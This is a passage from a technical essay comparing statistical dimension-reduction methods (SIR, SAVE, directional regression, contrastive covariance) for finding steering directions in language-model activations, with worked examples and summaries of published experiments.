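A graded response raises the limit. Suppose a model praises a user's essay when X₁ > 0, and the praise is effusive when X₂ > 0 as well. The rating Y is 0 for no praise, 1 for mild praise and 2 for effusive praise. The three slice means are (−0.80, 0), (0.80, −0.80) and (0.80, 0.80), which span the plane. The eigenvalues of V are 0.64 along X₁ and 0.32 along X₂. Each eigenvalue is the share of the variance along its direction that lies between slices, and Li showed that the first SIR direction is the combination of coordinates that Y predicts best. Collapsing the rating to praise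 against no praise gives δ along (1, 0), while collapsing it to effusive praise against everything else gives δ along (1, 1). Each binary label yields one direction in the central subspace, and the two directions together span it.

Even when a behavior depends on one direction, splitting a graded response in two wastes information. Suppose Y and X₁ are jointly normal with squared correlation 0.5, and nothing else matters. With many slices the leading eigenvalue λ approaches 0.5. With a split at the median it is 2/π times that, about 0.32. For normal activations, Li approximates the expected error, measured as one minus the squared correlation between the estimated and true combinations, by

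(p − 1)/n × (1/λ − 1)

where n is the number of examples. The median split raises this error by a factor of 2.1, so it would take about twice as many examples to make up for it.

The exact number of slices matters less. In the simulation from the first section, at the lower noise level, the squared correlation for the harder of the two directions averaged 0.83 with 5 slices, 0.88 with 10 and 0.89 with 20. Li argued that the estimate converges at the usual rate even with only two observations in each slice. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017), which applies SIR to computer simulations, recommends having enough samples in each slice for a reliable mean, and follows Li in making the slices about equally large. For 1,000 replies rated from 0 to 100, 10 slices of 100 replies each would be reasonable. If many replies share a rating, equal slices may be impossible, and the number of slices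 can't exceed the number of distinct ratings.

Adding slices does not help when the response is symmetric about the mean. Suppose a model remarks on a user's tone when a message is unusually formal or unusually casual, with equal probability in each case. If the activations are also symmetric, the formal and casual ends cancel in every slice, as with the squared dependence in the first section, and both δ and Σ⁻¹δ are zero in the population. The same cancellation can remove one direction of a larger subspace and leave the rest, which is harder to notice. Jin and Luo's conditions for SIR to recover the whole central subspace include an asymmetric effect and a response with more than d possible values.

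In a sample, δ is never exactly zero. With 1,600 independent coordinates of variance 1 and 1,000 examples per class, noise alone gives it a length of about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the real difference in the two-coordinate example. Many steering methods scale the vector to length 1, so its length can no longer help distinguish a real difference from noise. A simple check is to compute δ separately on two halves of the data and take the cosine between the two estimates. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosine is near zero if both estimates are pure noise. A high cosine shows that the mean difference is real, but not that it lies in the central subspace.

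### What the mean difference is optimal for

Against all this stands a theorem in favor of δ. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, h₊ from a response that shows a behavior and h₋ from a matching response that does not. They look for the vector v that minimizes

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

This is the average squared distance between a negative activation after steering and its positive partner. The mean difference δ minimizes it because, with D = h₊ − h₋, the objective equals E‖D − δ‖² + ‖δ − v‖², and only the second term depends on v. The theorem's only assumption about the distribution is that both classes have finite means.

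The result is correct, and the minimizer would stay the same even if the squared distance weighted some directions more than others. The result is consistent with Li's theorem because the two concern different tasks. The vector δ is the average displacement from one class to the other, while Σ⁻¹δ is a set of weights for predicting the label from an activation. In the two-coordinate example, δ includes 1.28 units of X₂ because the mean of X₂ differs between the classes.

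The objective is a weak guide to controlling behavior because it has no term for what the model does after the shift. A vector could land far from the positive activations and still produce the behavior, if the difference lies in directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. δ is optimal in the sense that it best matches activations. Experiments would have to show whether it is also best at changing replies.

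Im and Li tested this on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and seven behaviors. They compared the mean difference with the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) of the paired differences, the first principal component of the activations, and the weights of a logistic classifier. They applied all four vectors at layer 13 and tuned the strength on validation data. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviors. For corrigibility, that probability was 86%, against 79% for the classifier and 64% for each of the principal components. For wealth seeking, the figures were 64%, 56% and 54%.

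The open-ended results are less clear. GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 10, and the score was the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted. The mean difference did best on four behaviors and the classifier on three, including corrigibility, where the classifier scored 7.6 and the mean difference 2.3. Averaged over all seven, the classifier scored higher, 1.65 to 1.09. On questions that the unsteered model already answered in the target way, the mean difference lowered the probability of the target answer for every behavior, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it by 1 to 12. This is consistent with the objective, which depends on how the shift moves negative activations but not on how it moves positive ones.

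These results don't cleanly compare δ with Σ⁻¹δ. Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which made it much shorter than the mean difference, and they allowed multipliers only up to 3. In their plots for corrigibility, the two directions looked similar, and they attribute the classifier's weaker result there to its length. After 1,000 training steps in thousands of dimensions, the classifier's weights may well also lie somewhere between δ and Σ⁻¹δ, because with balanced classes the first gradient step of logistic regression from zero weights is exactly along δ, and later steps bring in the covariance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* examines intermediate directions more explicitly, using (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ, which equals Fisher's direction when λ = 0 and approaches the direction of δ as λ grows.

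### Distant directions that detect equally well

Llorente-Saguer measured how far apart two good directions can be in real models. Both directions were fitted to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the same 100 examples of each, but from different activations. The first direction was the plain mean difference between activations at the last token, which Arditi and colleagues also used in their work on refusal. The second used each coordinate's largest value over all the tokens. It started as a mean difference and was then optimized further to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

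In four chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart. Each detected harmful intent almost perfectly on its own kind of activation, with mean AUROCs of 0.991 for the last-token direction and 0.990 for the other. When Llorente-Saguer tested each direction on the other's kind of activation, the last-token direction still scored 0.940 and the other 0.983.

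Part of the angle is expected because the two methods define X differently and so have different central subspaces, and a vector of maxima is not the model's activation at any position. The swapped scores are harder to explain this way. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, where both directions come from the same layer, the mean difference scored 0.986 on last-token activations, and the other direction, 72 degrees away, scored 0.975 on the same activations. If the classes were spherical normal clouds, a direction at that angle could score only about 0.75. So the spherical case, in which δ needs no correction, seems to describe this layer poorly. The example with 100 correlated coordinates showed the same pattern, with δ 98% accurate even though it was 83 degrees from the central subspace.

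Across 12 models, the mean difference δ on max-pooled activations was about 82 degrees from the direction in which harmless prompts varied most. If the variance were equal in every other direction, whitening could turn δ by no more than 8 degrees. A larger angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ would have to come from unequal variance among the many remaining directions, which have less variance and are harder to estimate.

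Llorente-Saguer then subtracted the component along the mean difference from the recorded last-token activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. The new direction still reached a mean AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The subtraction makes the two class means equal in the fitting data, so the remaining signal must come from another difference between the two distributions, such as their shape, or from differences between the fitting and test prompts.

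## Using class covariances: SAVE and directional regression

Two classes with equal means can still have different covariances, and SAVE and directional regression (DR) use that difference. Both methods can find several directions from a yes-or-no label, while SIR can find at most one. But they need one more assumption than SIR and considerably more data.

### The SAVE procedure

SAVE differs from SIR only in the matrix it builds:

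1. Whiten and slice the activations as for SIR. Z is again the whitened activation and pₕ the share of examples in slice h.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Cₕ of Z within each slice.
3. Form the matrix M_SAVE = Σₕ pₕ(I − Cₕ)² and take its d leading eigenvectors.
4. Multiply each by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original coordinates.

After whitening, the overall covariance is the identity matrix I, so I − Cₕ measures how much the spread in slice h differs from the overall spread. Squaring these differences keeps them from canceling when, as often happens, one class varies more than average along a direction and the other varies less.

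The extra assumption is the constant variance condition: the covariance of Z, given its projection onto the central subspace, must not depend on where that projection falls. Normal activations satisfy this condition too. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the central subspace in whitened coordinates. Linearity then means that E(Z | PZ) = PZ. Constant variance means that Var(Z | PZ) is a fixed matrix, which has to be I − P because PZ itself accounts for the rest of the total variance. Given PZ, the slice holds no further information about Z, so the variance within a slice splits into two parts:

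Cₕ = (I − P) + PCₕP

Rearranging gives I − Cₕ = P(I − Cₕ)P. Every column of this matrix lies in the central subspace, and so does every leading eigenvector of M_SAVE.

### What SAVE finds with two classes

*Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (Cook and Lee, 1999) compared SIR, SAVE and a third existing method for yes-or-no responses, and introduced a new one, difference of covariances. As a short calculation shows, SAVE improves on SIR in this setting by also using the difference between the two classes' covariances.

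Let π be the share of examples that show the behavior, C₊ and C₋ the two class covariances in whitened coordinates, and D = C₊ − C₋. Let V be the SIR matrix from the previous section, whose only direction is the whitened mean difference. The total variance is the variance between the classes plus the average variance within them, so I = V + πC₊ + (1 − π)C₋. It follows that

I − C₊ = V − (1 − π)D
I − C₋ = V + πD

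Squaring both, weighting them by π and 1 − π, and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

M_SAVE = V² + π(1 − π)D²

Neither term has negative eigenvalues, so one cannot cancel the other, and the column space of M_SAVE contains the directions of both. In the original coordinates, these are Σ⁻¹δ and the columns of Σ⁻¹(Σ₊ − Σ₋), where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the class covariances. With two classes, SAVE therefore recovers the SIR direction and the directions of the whitened covariance difference. In *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Cook and Forzani (2008) write the subspace for any number of slices as Σ⁻¹ times the span of the matrices Σ − Σₕ, where Σₕ is the covariance within slice h.

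The second term recovers the direction that SIR missed in the previous section's example, where a model replied cheerfully if a review was positive (X₁ > 0) or the conversation was chatty (X₂ > 0). SIR could find only (1, 1). In the quarter of cases without a cheerful reply, both coordinates are negative, and the variance along (1, −1) is 0.36, compared with 1.21 in the other cases. SAVE has an eigenvalue of 0.195 along (1, 1) and 0.135 along (1, −1), so it recovers the whole plane from a binary label. Ablating that plane would stop both the review and the chattiness from affecting the reply, whereas ablating (1, 1) alone made every reply cheerful.

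SAVE can miss part of the central subspace. Li and Wang prove that, under the linearity and constant variance conditions, SAVE recovers the whole subspace if, for every direction in it, the mean or mean square of the activations along that direction differs between slices. For example, SAVE misses a direction along which two classes have the same mean and variance and differ only in skewness.

### Directional regression

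Li and Wang derived DR from pairs of examples. They considered the difference between the whitened activations of one example from slice h and another from slice k. Along a direction outside the central subspace, the mean squared difference is 2 for every pair of slices, because each example contributes a variance of 1. It can differ from 2 along a direction inside the subspace, depending on the slices. DR squares these deviations from 2 and averages them over all pairs of slices.

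Comparing every pair of examples would be slow, but expanding the square leaves only averages within slices. The procedure is then:

1. Whiten and slice the data as for SAVE.
2. In each slice, compute the mean mₕ and the second moment Sₕ, which is the average of ZZᵀ and equals Cₕ + mₕmₕᵀ.
3. Form the SIR matrix V from the slice means, and let tr(V) be the sum of its diagonal entries.
4. Form M_DR = 2Σₕ pₕ(Sₕ − I)² + 2V² + 2tr(V)V.
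5. Take the d leading eigenvectors and multiply each by Σ^(−1/2).

SIR, SAVE and DR need only the count, mean and second moment of each slice, which a program can accumulate as it runs prompts through the model, without storing the activations. At the end, it can whiten these statistics using the overall mean and covariance. For data spread over several machines, *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces SIR exactly by combining slice means. For SAVE and DR, its method sends only the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues from each machine to reduce communication, so the result is approximate.

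With two equally common classes, the formulas simplify to

M_SAVE = V² + D²/4
M_DR = 4V² + D²/2

DR thus weights the means twice as heavily, relative to the covariances, as SAVE does. With unlimited data, the two methods span the same subspace. Li and Wang prove this for any number of slices, without the linearity or constant variance condition. Any advantage of DR must therefore come from greater accuracy in finite samples, or from ranking the directions differently, which matters when a researcher keeps only a few.

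### A symmetric behavior and a monotone one

The previous section's model, which remarks on unusually formal or casual messages, is a symmetric case. Let X₁ be a standard normal coordinate that tracks formality, and let the behavior occur when |X₁| > 0.6745, which happens half the time. The other coordinates are independent of X₁ and have no effect on the behavior.

Both class means are zero, so SIR's eigenvalue is 0. The variance of X₁ is 1.857 when the behavior fires and 0.143 when it does not. Each differs from the overall variance of 1 by 0.857, so SAVE's eigenvalue is 0.857² = 0.735. DR uses the mean squared difference in X₁ between pairs of examples, which is 3.71 when the behavior fires in both, 0.29 when it fires in neither, and 2 when it fires in only one. DR's eigenvalue is the average squared departure of these values from 2, which is 1.47.

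If the behavior instead fires when X₁ > 0, the class means are 0.798 and −0.798, and SIR's eigenvalue is 0.798² = 0.637. The variance within each class is 1 − 0.637 = 0.363. This is less than the overall variance of 1, so SAVE also detects the direction, with an eigenvalue of 0.637² = 0.405. The class covariances are equal, so D = 0 and DR's eigenvalue of 4 × 0.405 = 1.62 comes entirely from the means.

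An eigenvalue is meaningful relative to those that the same method produces from noise. Its raw size is not comparable across methods, because multiplying a matrix by 10 multiplies its eigenvalues by 10 and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. DR's larger eigenvalues therefore don't show that it is the best method in both cases.

If the label is unrelated to the activations, all eigenvalues would be zero with unlimited data. In a sample of n = 1,000 examples with p = 100 coordinates and classes of equal size, SIR's eigenvalue still averages p/n = 0.1. SAVE's largest eigenvalue is near 4(p/n)(1 − p/n) = 0.36 according to random matrix theory, and DR's is about twice that. The table compares these noise levels with the two examples and with a weaker trend, in which two normal classes have the same covariance and their means are one within-class standard deviation apart.

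| | SIR | SAVE | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: fires when \|X₁\| > 0.6745 | 0 | 0.735 | 1.47 |
| Monotone: fires when X₁ > 0 | 0.637 | 0.405 | 1.62 |
| Weak trend: means one standard deviation apart | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Largest eigenvalue from noise (p = 100, n = 1,000) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

In the monotone example, the eigenvalue is 6.4 times the noise level for SIR, 1.1 times for SAVE and 2.3 times for DR. In the symmetric example, it is twice the noise level for both SAVE and DR. DR has no advantage in this case because V = 0, which makes its matrix exactly twice SAVE's. A researcher can estimate the noise level for a real dataset by shuffling the labels and rerunning the method.

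The noise becomes extreme when a class has fewer examples than the activation has coordinates. GPT-2-XL activations have 1,600 coordinates, so with 1,000 examples per class, the recorded activations of each class have no variance in about 600 directions. SAVE gives all of these directions, roughly 1,200 across the two classes, an eigenvalue of 1, higher than the 0.735 of the real direction in the symmetric example.

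### Why SAVE is inefficient on monotone trends

The problem is clearest for the weak trend, where SIR's eigenvalue is 0.20. By Li's approximation, SIR's estimated direction would have a squared correlation of roughly 0.6 with the true one. SAVE's eigenvalue is the square of SIR's, 0.04, which is a ninth of SAVE's noise level, so its leading eigenvectors would be mostly noise. DR's eigenvalue is four times SAVE's, or 0.16, but its noise level is twice as high, and it also fails.

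When the classes differ only in their means, SAVE has two disadvantages compared with SIR. The mean difference enters its matrix as V², and squaring shrinks a weak signal more than a strong one. SAVE also adds the term D²/4, which SIR leaves out. This term is zero in the population, but in the sample it can only add noise, because it depends on thousands of estimated covariances.

Published simulations fit this account. In Cook and Forzani's test with a linear trend, eight predictors and 500 observations, SIR, SAVE and DR performed about equally well when the trend was strong. As it weakened, SAVE and DR deteriorated quickly, especially SAVE. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* also notes that SAVE does poorly compared with SIR when there are few observations, and cites advice to try both. *Trace Pursuit* (2014) describes SIR as better suited to a shift in location between classes and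 SAVE to a difference in scale.

The advantage of DR is greatest when a response has both symmetric and monotone effects. Li and Wang simulated 500 observations of 20 normal predictors, two combinations of which affected the response. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 4, where one correct direction and one completely wrong one give 2. When one effect was symmetric and the other nearly monotone, the mean error was 1.74 for SIR, 1.05 for SAVE and 0.25 for DR. When both were symmetric, it was 3.42 for SIR, 0.47 for SAVE and 0.45 for DR. When both were nearly monotone, it was 1.54 for SIR, 1.79 for SAVE and 1.52 for DR.

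DR did poorly when one direction affected the average response and the other only its variability, as in the formality example of the first section. Its error was 1.66, compared with 0.71 for simple contour regression, an older and slower method from the same family. Cook and Forzani strengthened the symmetric effect in the mixed simulation and found that, as it came to dominate the response, both SAVE and DR stopped recovering the monotone direction.

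Slice size matters more for these methods than for SIR because they estimate a covariance matrix within each slice. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) proves that SAVE converges at the usual 1/√n rate when the response takes finitely many values, but behaves quite differently from SIR when the response is continuous. According to *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018), the error depends on the number of examples in the slices and grows as the gap narrows between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one discarded. The dependence on slice size favors using a few large slices for a behavior rated from 0 to 100. Cook and Forzani usually use between 5 and 15 slices.

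Li and Wang's analysis of 1,499 handwritten zeros and nines, each described by 16 numbers, shows what the covariances can add. SIR separated the digits along its single direction. The first three SAVE directions showed that the nines varied more than the zeros, but did not separate them by location. The first DR direction was roughly the same as SIR's, and the next two showed the difference in spread. A classifier could use both location and spread, because a digit halfway between the two groups along the first direction but far out along the others is probably a nine. The classes were nearly equal in size, so the simplified formulas roughly apply, and DR's heavier weight on the means probably explains why it ranked the location direction first.

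Cook and Forzani avoid choosing a weight at all. If each class is normal, the likelihood itself determines how much a difference in means should count against a difference in spread. Their estimator, likelihood acquired directions (LAD), looks for the d-dimensional subspace, with basis B, that maximizes

½ log|BᵀΣB| − ½ Σₕ pₕ log|BᵀΣₕB|

where the bars denote a determinant. This is large when the classes are compact within the subspace compared with the data as a whole. The monotone example scores 0.51 and the symmetric example 0.33, so for once the two numbers are on the same scale. LAD has the same population target as SAVE. In the simulations it did at least about as well as DR, and much better when a strong symmetric effect hid a monotone one. SIR still had a slight edge on weak linear trends. LAD has no closed-form solution, however, and the search can stop at a local maximum, so Cook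 and Forzani start it from the SAVE or DR estimate. Their tests had at most 20 predictors, a long way from the thousands of coordinates in an activation.

### Contrastive covariance on language models

The closest test on language models comes from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026). It introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which uses second moments to refine a mean difference. CCS builds on contrastive PCA, a 2018 method that looks for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. Contrastive PCA takes the leading eigenvectors of Σ_target − αΣ_background, where α sets how strongly to penalize background variance.

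CCS extends this to many classes, such as several emotions. It first averages the class means to get a common center. For each class c, let δ_c be the class mean minus this center. The scatter of the class around the center is

G_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

For a target class t, CCS takes the k leading eigenvectors of

A = G_t − r × (the average of G_c over the other classes)

where r sets the penalty on variation in the other classes. These eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix W, and the steering vector is WWᵀδ_t, the part of the target's displacement that lies in their span.

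The experiments covered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and four domains: a broad set of concepts from the AxBench benchmark, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and truthfulness. CCS scored higher than all six other activation methods in all 12 combinations of model and domain, but the margins varied widely. For personality in Llama-3.1-8B, CCS scored 83.1 out of 100 and the next-best method scored 82.9. On AxBench, which uses a scale from 0 to 2, CCS beat the plain mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points, an improvement of 75% to 151%. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than CCS on AxBench. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, prompting scored 1.03 and CCS scored 0.84.

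Some of this advantage came from tuning k and r for each concept. With both fixed at the same values everywhere, CCS still won 10 of the 12 comparisons. The projection by itself, applied to the ordinary mean difference, added 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench.

A planted confounder gives a more direct test of what the projection removes. On the topic-skewed data described in the section on datasets, the unprojected vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the projected vector scored 0.543. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction explicitly gave 0.583, so CCS recovered most of the loss without those labels. Projection reduced the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071.

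These results are limited evidence about SAVE because CCS differs from it. CCS does not whiten the data, so directions with large variance dominate. For example, if one direction has variance 100 in the target class and 90 in the other, and a second direction has variances 3 and 0.1, CCS would rank the first higher because its difference is larger (10 against 2.9). SAVE uses relative differences and gives the first an eigenvalue of only 0.003, against 0.875 for the second.

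CCS also keeps only directions along which the target varies more than the other classes. In the symmetric example, it keeps X₁ if the target is the firing class but not if the target is the quiet class. SAVE squares the difference, so its result is the same in both cases. With two classes and r = 1, the δ_cδ_cᵀ terms cancel because both class means are equally far from the center. The matrix A then reduces to the raw difference of covariances, so if the covariances are equal, A is zero and identifies no directions. Using many classes or a different r avoids this.

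The largest difference is that a CCS vector is always a projection of a difference in means, so it is zero in the symmetric example even if the subspace contains the right direction. The experiments are good evidence that second moments can help filter a mean difference, but they do not test whether a direction that appears only in the covariances can control a behavior. The six alternatives also did not include the whitened mean difference, Σ⁻¹δ, which shrinks high-variance nuisance directions too, as long as δ does not depend on them too heavily. The gain might therefore require separate class covariances, or Σ⁻¹δ might already provide most of it.

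### A second-moment criterion in a physics model

*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, November 2026) compares a mean difference, a whitened mean difference and a second-moment criterion on one network, a transformer with about 3 million parameters that generates simulated particle collisions. Some collisions produce a Z boson, which can decay into two muons whose combined mass is close to 91 GeV (GeV is the unit physicists use for particle masses). These decays form a peak in the mass spectrum, and the researchers wanted a steering vector that would move the peak and leave the rest alone. Since the output consists of physical quantities, they could measure side effects directly, without a model or a person to rate them.

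Vectors built from activations, using a mean difference and a linear probe, changed the spectrum in ways that made no physical sense. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues then turned to gradients: for each muon pair, they computed how its mass would respond to a small change in each coordinate of the activations. They scaled every gradient to length 1, grouped the pairs by mass, and compared three ways of choosing a vector ξ:

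- The mean difference points from the average gradient of the other groups to that of the Z group.
- Fisher's criterion multiplies this difference by the inverse of the summed covariances.
- The Fukunaga–Koontz criterion, from 1970, maximizes ξᵀQ_Zξ / ξᵀ(Q_Z + Q_other)ξ, where each Q is the average of gradient times its transpose within a group.

They chose a strength for each method so that all three moved the Z peak about equally far, then measured the average relative change in the number of muon pairs per mass bin below 60 GeV, where nothing should have changed. The change was 0.112 for the second-moment criterion and 0.363 for the mean difference. Whitening the mean difference, as Fisher's criterion does, roughly doubled this side effect to 0.718.

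They explain that responses can cancel in a mean. If half the other pairs become heavier and half become lighter by the same amount, their average gradient along ξ is zero even though every pair has moved. Fisher's criterion limits the spread of the pairs' responses but allows them all to shift together. A second moment is small only if both the average response and the spread are small.

The Fukunaga–Koontz criterion is closely related to DR. For centered activations with two equally common classes, it has the same eigenvectors as DR's term Σₕ pₕ(Sₕ − I)². An eigenvector with criterion value q has eigenvalue (2q − 1)² in that term, so DR ranks directions with q = 0 and q = 1 equally high. The physicists kept only the direction with the largest q, which suits their goal of moving one group and leaving the others in place.

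The experiment, however, applied the criterion to gradients rather than activations, which is a larger difference from SAVE than the formula is. A gradient measures how the output would change if the activation changed, so this approach excludes directions that merely accompany the behavior, which SAVE and DR can pick up. The ranking of the three criteria also depends on the goal of leaving other outputs unchanged, which is not part of the SIR or SAVE objective. A language model steered with a sycophancy vector would fail this goal if the vector also changed its answers to unrelated questions.

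## Checking the linearity and constant variance conditions

The guarantees for SIR, SAVE and DR hold only if the activations have a suitable distribution. Otherwise, a method can converge to a direction that the behavior doesn't depend on, and more data doesn't help.

### What each condition requires

In the notation of the previous section, where Z is the whitened activation and P projects onto the central subspace, the linearity condition is

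E(Z | PZ) = PZ

and the constant variance condition is

Var(Z | PZ) = I − P

Suppose the central subspace is a single line. Linearity then means that, among activations at any given position along the line, every whitened coordinate perpendicular to it averages zero. Constant variance means that, at every position, these coordinates each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.

The whitened mean difference and SIR need only linearity, while SAVE and DR need both conditions. Y affects whether the conditions hold only by determining the central subspace. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, points out that the methods need the conditions to hold for "one particular projection", the one onto the central subspace. Since formality and sycophancy can have different central subspaces, the same activations can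 satisfy both conditions for formality and violate them for sycophancy.

Elliptical distributions satisfy linearity because of their symmetry. Whitening turns the ellipsoids of equal density into spheres, so reflecting through the central subspace leaves the distribution unchanged. This reflection keeps PZ fixed and reverses the sign of the component perpendicular to the subspace. Given PZ, that component must then have the same average as its negative, so its average is zero.

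A spherical distribution can violate the constant variance condition. Rotating the perpendicular coordinates among themselves leaves the distribution unchanged, so they all have the same variance at a given PZ, but that variance can depend on how far PZ is from the center. For a normal distribution, the variance is constant because perpendicular whitened coordinates are independent. For the heavy-tailed multivariate t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the variance given a single coordinate Z₁ is (3 + Z₁²)/4, which rises from 0.75 at the center to 1.75 two standard deviations out.

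Heavy tails of this kind do limited damage. For a behavior that occurs when |Z₁| is above its median, SAVE gives Z₁ an eigenvalue of 0.81 and every other coordinate 0.05, although none of the others affects the behavior. Z₁ still ranks first, but counting the nonzero eigenvalues would give a structural dimension of p instead of 1.

Leeb also cites a converse. If linearity holds for every direction, the whitened distribution is spherical, and if constant variance then holds for even one direction, the distribution is normal. No real dataset is exactly normal, so both conditions can't hold for every direction, but they still need to hold for the directions that matter. Steinberger and Leeb (2014) note in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* that both conditions hold exactly if the coordinates are independent and the central subspace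 is spanned by some of the coordinate axes, whatever each coordinate's distribution.

### Two distributions that violate them

In the earlier example, the model remarks on unusually formal or casual messages. X₁ is standard normal, and the behavior occurs when |X₁| > 0.6745. The rest of the network uses only X₁, so the central subspace and the readout subspace are both the line along X₁.

Suppose the layer also contains a coordinate that tracks how unusual the tone is:

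X₂ = X₁² + noise

where the noise is independent and has variance 1. Plotted against X₁, this coordinate follows a parabola, so linearity fails. The mean of X₁ is zero in both classes. The mean of X₂ is 1.857 when the behavior fires and 0.143 when it doesn't, so δ = (0, 1.714). Whitening can't repair this, because X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated and dividing by their variances leaves the direction as it was. Both δ and Σ⁻¹δ are exactly 90 degrees from the right line. Steering or ablating along X₂ would change nothing, even though X₂ helps to predict the behavior and the mean difference would pass the split-half check described earlier.

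The example only works with some noise. If X₂ were exactly X₁², X₂ alone would determine the behavior, and either line would keep all the information about Y. The two lines share only the origin, so there would be no smallest valid subspace for an estimator to find.

For the other violation, let X₂ = X₁W, where W is standard normal and independent of X₁. Given X₁, X₂ has mean zero and variance X₁², so linearity holds but constant variance fails. A scatterplot of X₂ against X₁ is narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. Since the behavior fires at the ends, the variance of X₂ is 1.857 when it fires and 0.143 when it doesn't, the same values as for X₁. SAVE therefore assigns equal importance to the two coordinates. A researcher who kept only one direction would get one in the plane of X₁ and X₂ determined by sampling noise.

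The table gives the eigenvalues that each method would assign with unlimited data.

| | Parabola: X₁ | Parabola: X₂ | Bow tie: X₁ | Bow tie: X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| SAVE | 0.735 | 0.233 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| DR | 1.47 | 0.59 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

SAVE and DR rank X₁ first in the parabola example, but their theorems don't guarantee this, and they would still estimate two dimensions instead of one.

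A violation biases the estimated subspace only if it makes the mean or variance of an irrelevant coordinate differ between the two behavior classes. If the behavior occurred when X₁ > 0, X₂ in the parabola example would have the same mean in both classes, and SIR would correctly point along X₁. In the bow tie example, X₂ would have variance 1 in both classes, and SAVE would find only X₁.

### The high-dimensional defense

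Statisticians have a general argument for not worrying much about either condition. It rests on a result that Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*. *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2009) summarizes the result as showing that, for large collections of high-dimensional data, most one-dimensional projections are approximately normal. If projections look normal, they might also be expected to have linear conditional means and constant conditional variances.

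That last step needs its own proof. As Leeb explains, two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a result about most pairs gives little information about the pairs that are close together. It also doesn't cover the worst case, which matters because linearity has to hold for every perpendicular coordinate at once.

In *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data* (1993), Hall and Ker-Chau Li fixed one direction and looked for a second direction whose average, given the position along the first, was as nonlinear as possible. They showed that when the dimension is large, even this relationship is nearly linear for most choices of the first direction. Leeb proved the corresponding result for constant variance. Steinberger and Leeb extended both results to several directions at once, with explicit error bounds.

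Those bounds are weaker than the theorem's summary suggests. They become small only if d/log p is small, where d is the number of directions and p the number of coordinates. A GPT-2-XL activation has 1,600 coordinates, and log 1,600 is only 7.4. With the constants that Steinberger and Leeb state, the bound on the share of exceptional directions can't fall below 100% until p exceeds e⁵⁷, or about 6 × 10²⁴, even for d = 1. They say they don't know whether the bounds are tight, and in benign cases linearity holds far better than the bounds guarantee. For 1,600 independent exponential coordinates and a random direction, a standard expansion gives a departure from linearity of about 0.13 at two standard deviations from the mean, where the linear part has length 2.

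A bigger problem is that "most" refers to directions drawn uniformly at random. The central subspace of a behavior isn't a random draw, so the theorem is little help. If we add 1,598 independent normal coordinates to the parabola example, nearly every direction in the resulting space approximately satisfies linearity, but the one direction that the behavior depends on still violates it completely. Steinberger and Leeb acknowledge that their method can't handle a fixed subspace together with a fixed distribution.

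Training gives particular reason to doubt these conditions, because it creates directions that distinguish one kind of text from another, and activations can form clusters along them. Random projections would hide the clusters. In 1,600 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.025 with any given direction, so two clusters 10 standard deviations apart would appear only 0.25 standard deviations apart. In *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) warn against inferring multivariate normality from several projections that look normal.

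They also show that, as p grows, most low-dimensional projections approach one common distribution if and only if the distribution of ‖X‖²/p converges and XᵀX′/p goes to zero, where X and X′ are independently drawn activations. The common distribution is a mixture of spherical normal distributions whose variances follow the limiting distribution of ‖X‖²/p. It is a single normal distribution only if nearly all activations have the same length. If lengths vary, most projections satisfy linearity but violate constant variance, as with the t distribution above. In one of their examples, only a handful of coordinates are nonzero at a time, and those are large. The squared length then depends on how many are nonzero, so it varies widely however large p becomes.

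So the defense is stronger for SIR than for SAVE and DR, but it does not cover the subspace of interest for any of the three methods. It is still a fair reason to expect irrelevant directions to cause little trouble.

### What is known about activation distributions

As of late 2026, there appear to be no published tests of either condition on a language model's activations. The closest measurement is of curvature, in *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used activations from datasets about self-awareness, wealth seeking, corrigibility and power seeking. Raval, Song and colleagues trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, to learn the surface on which a dataset's activations lie. For 500 random pairs of activations per dataset, they divided the distance along the surface by the straight-line distance.

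On a flat surface the ratio would be close to 1. Many pairs had much higher ratios, and the distortion varied between concepts. Raval and colleagues conclude that a flat geometry describes the activations poorly. Some of the distortion may come from the method, which is designed to lengthen paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, and these regions are likely to have little data.

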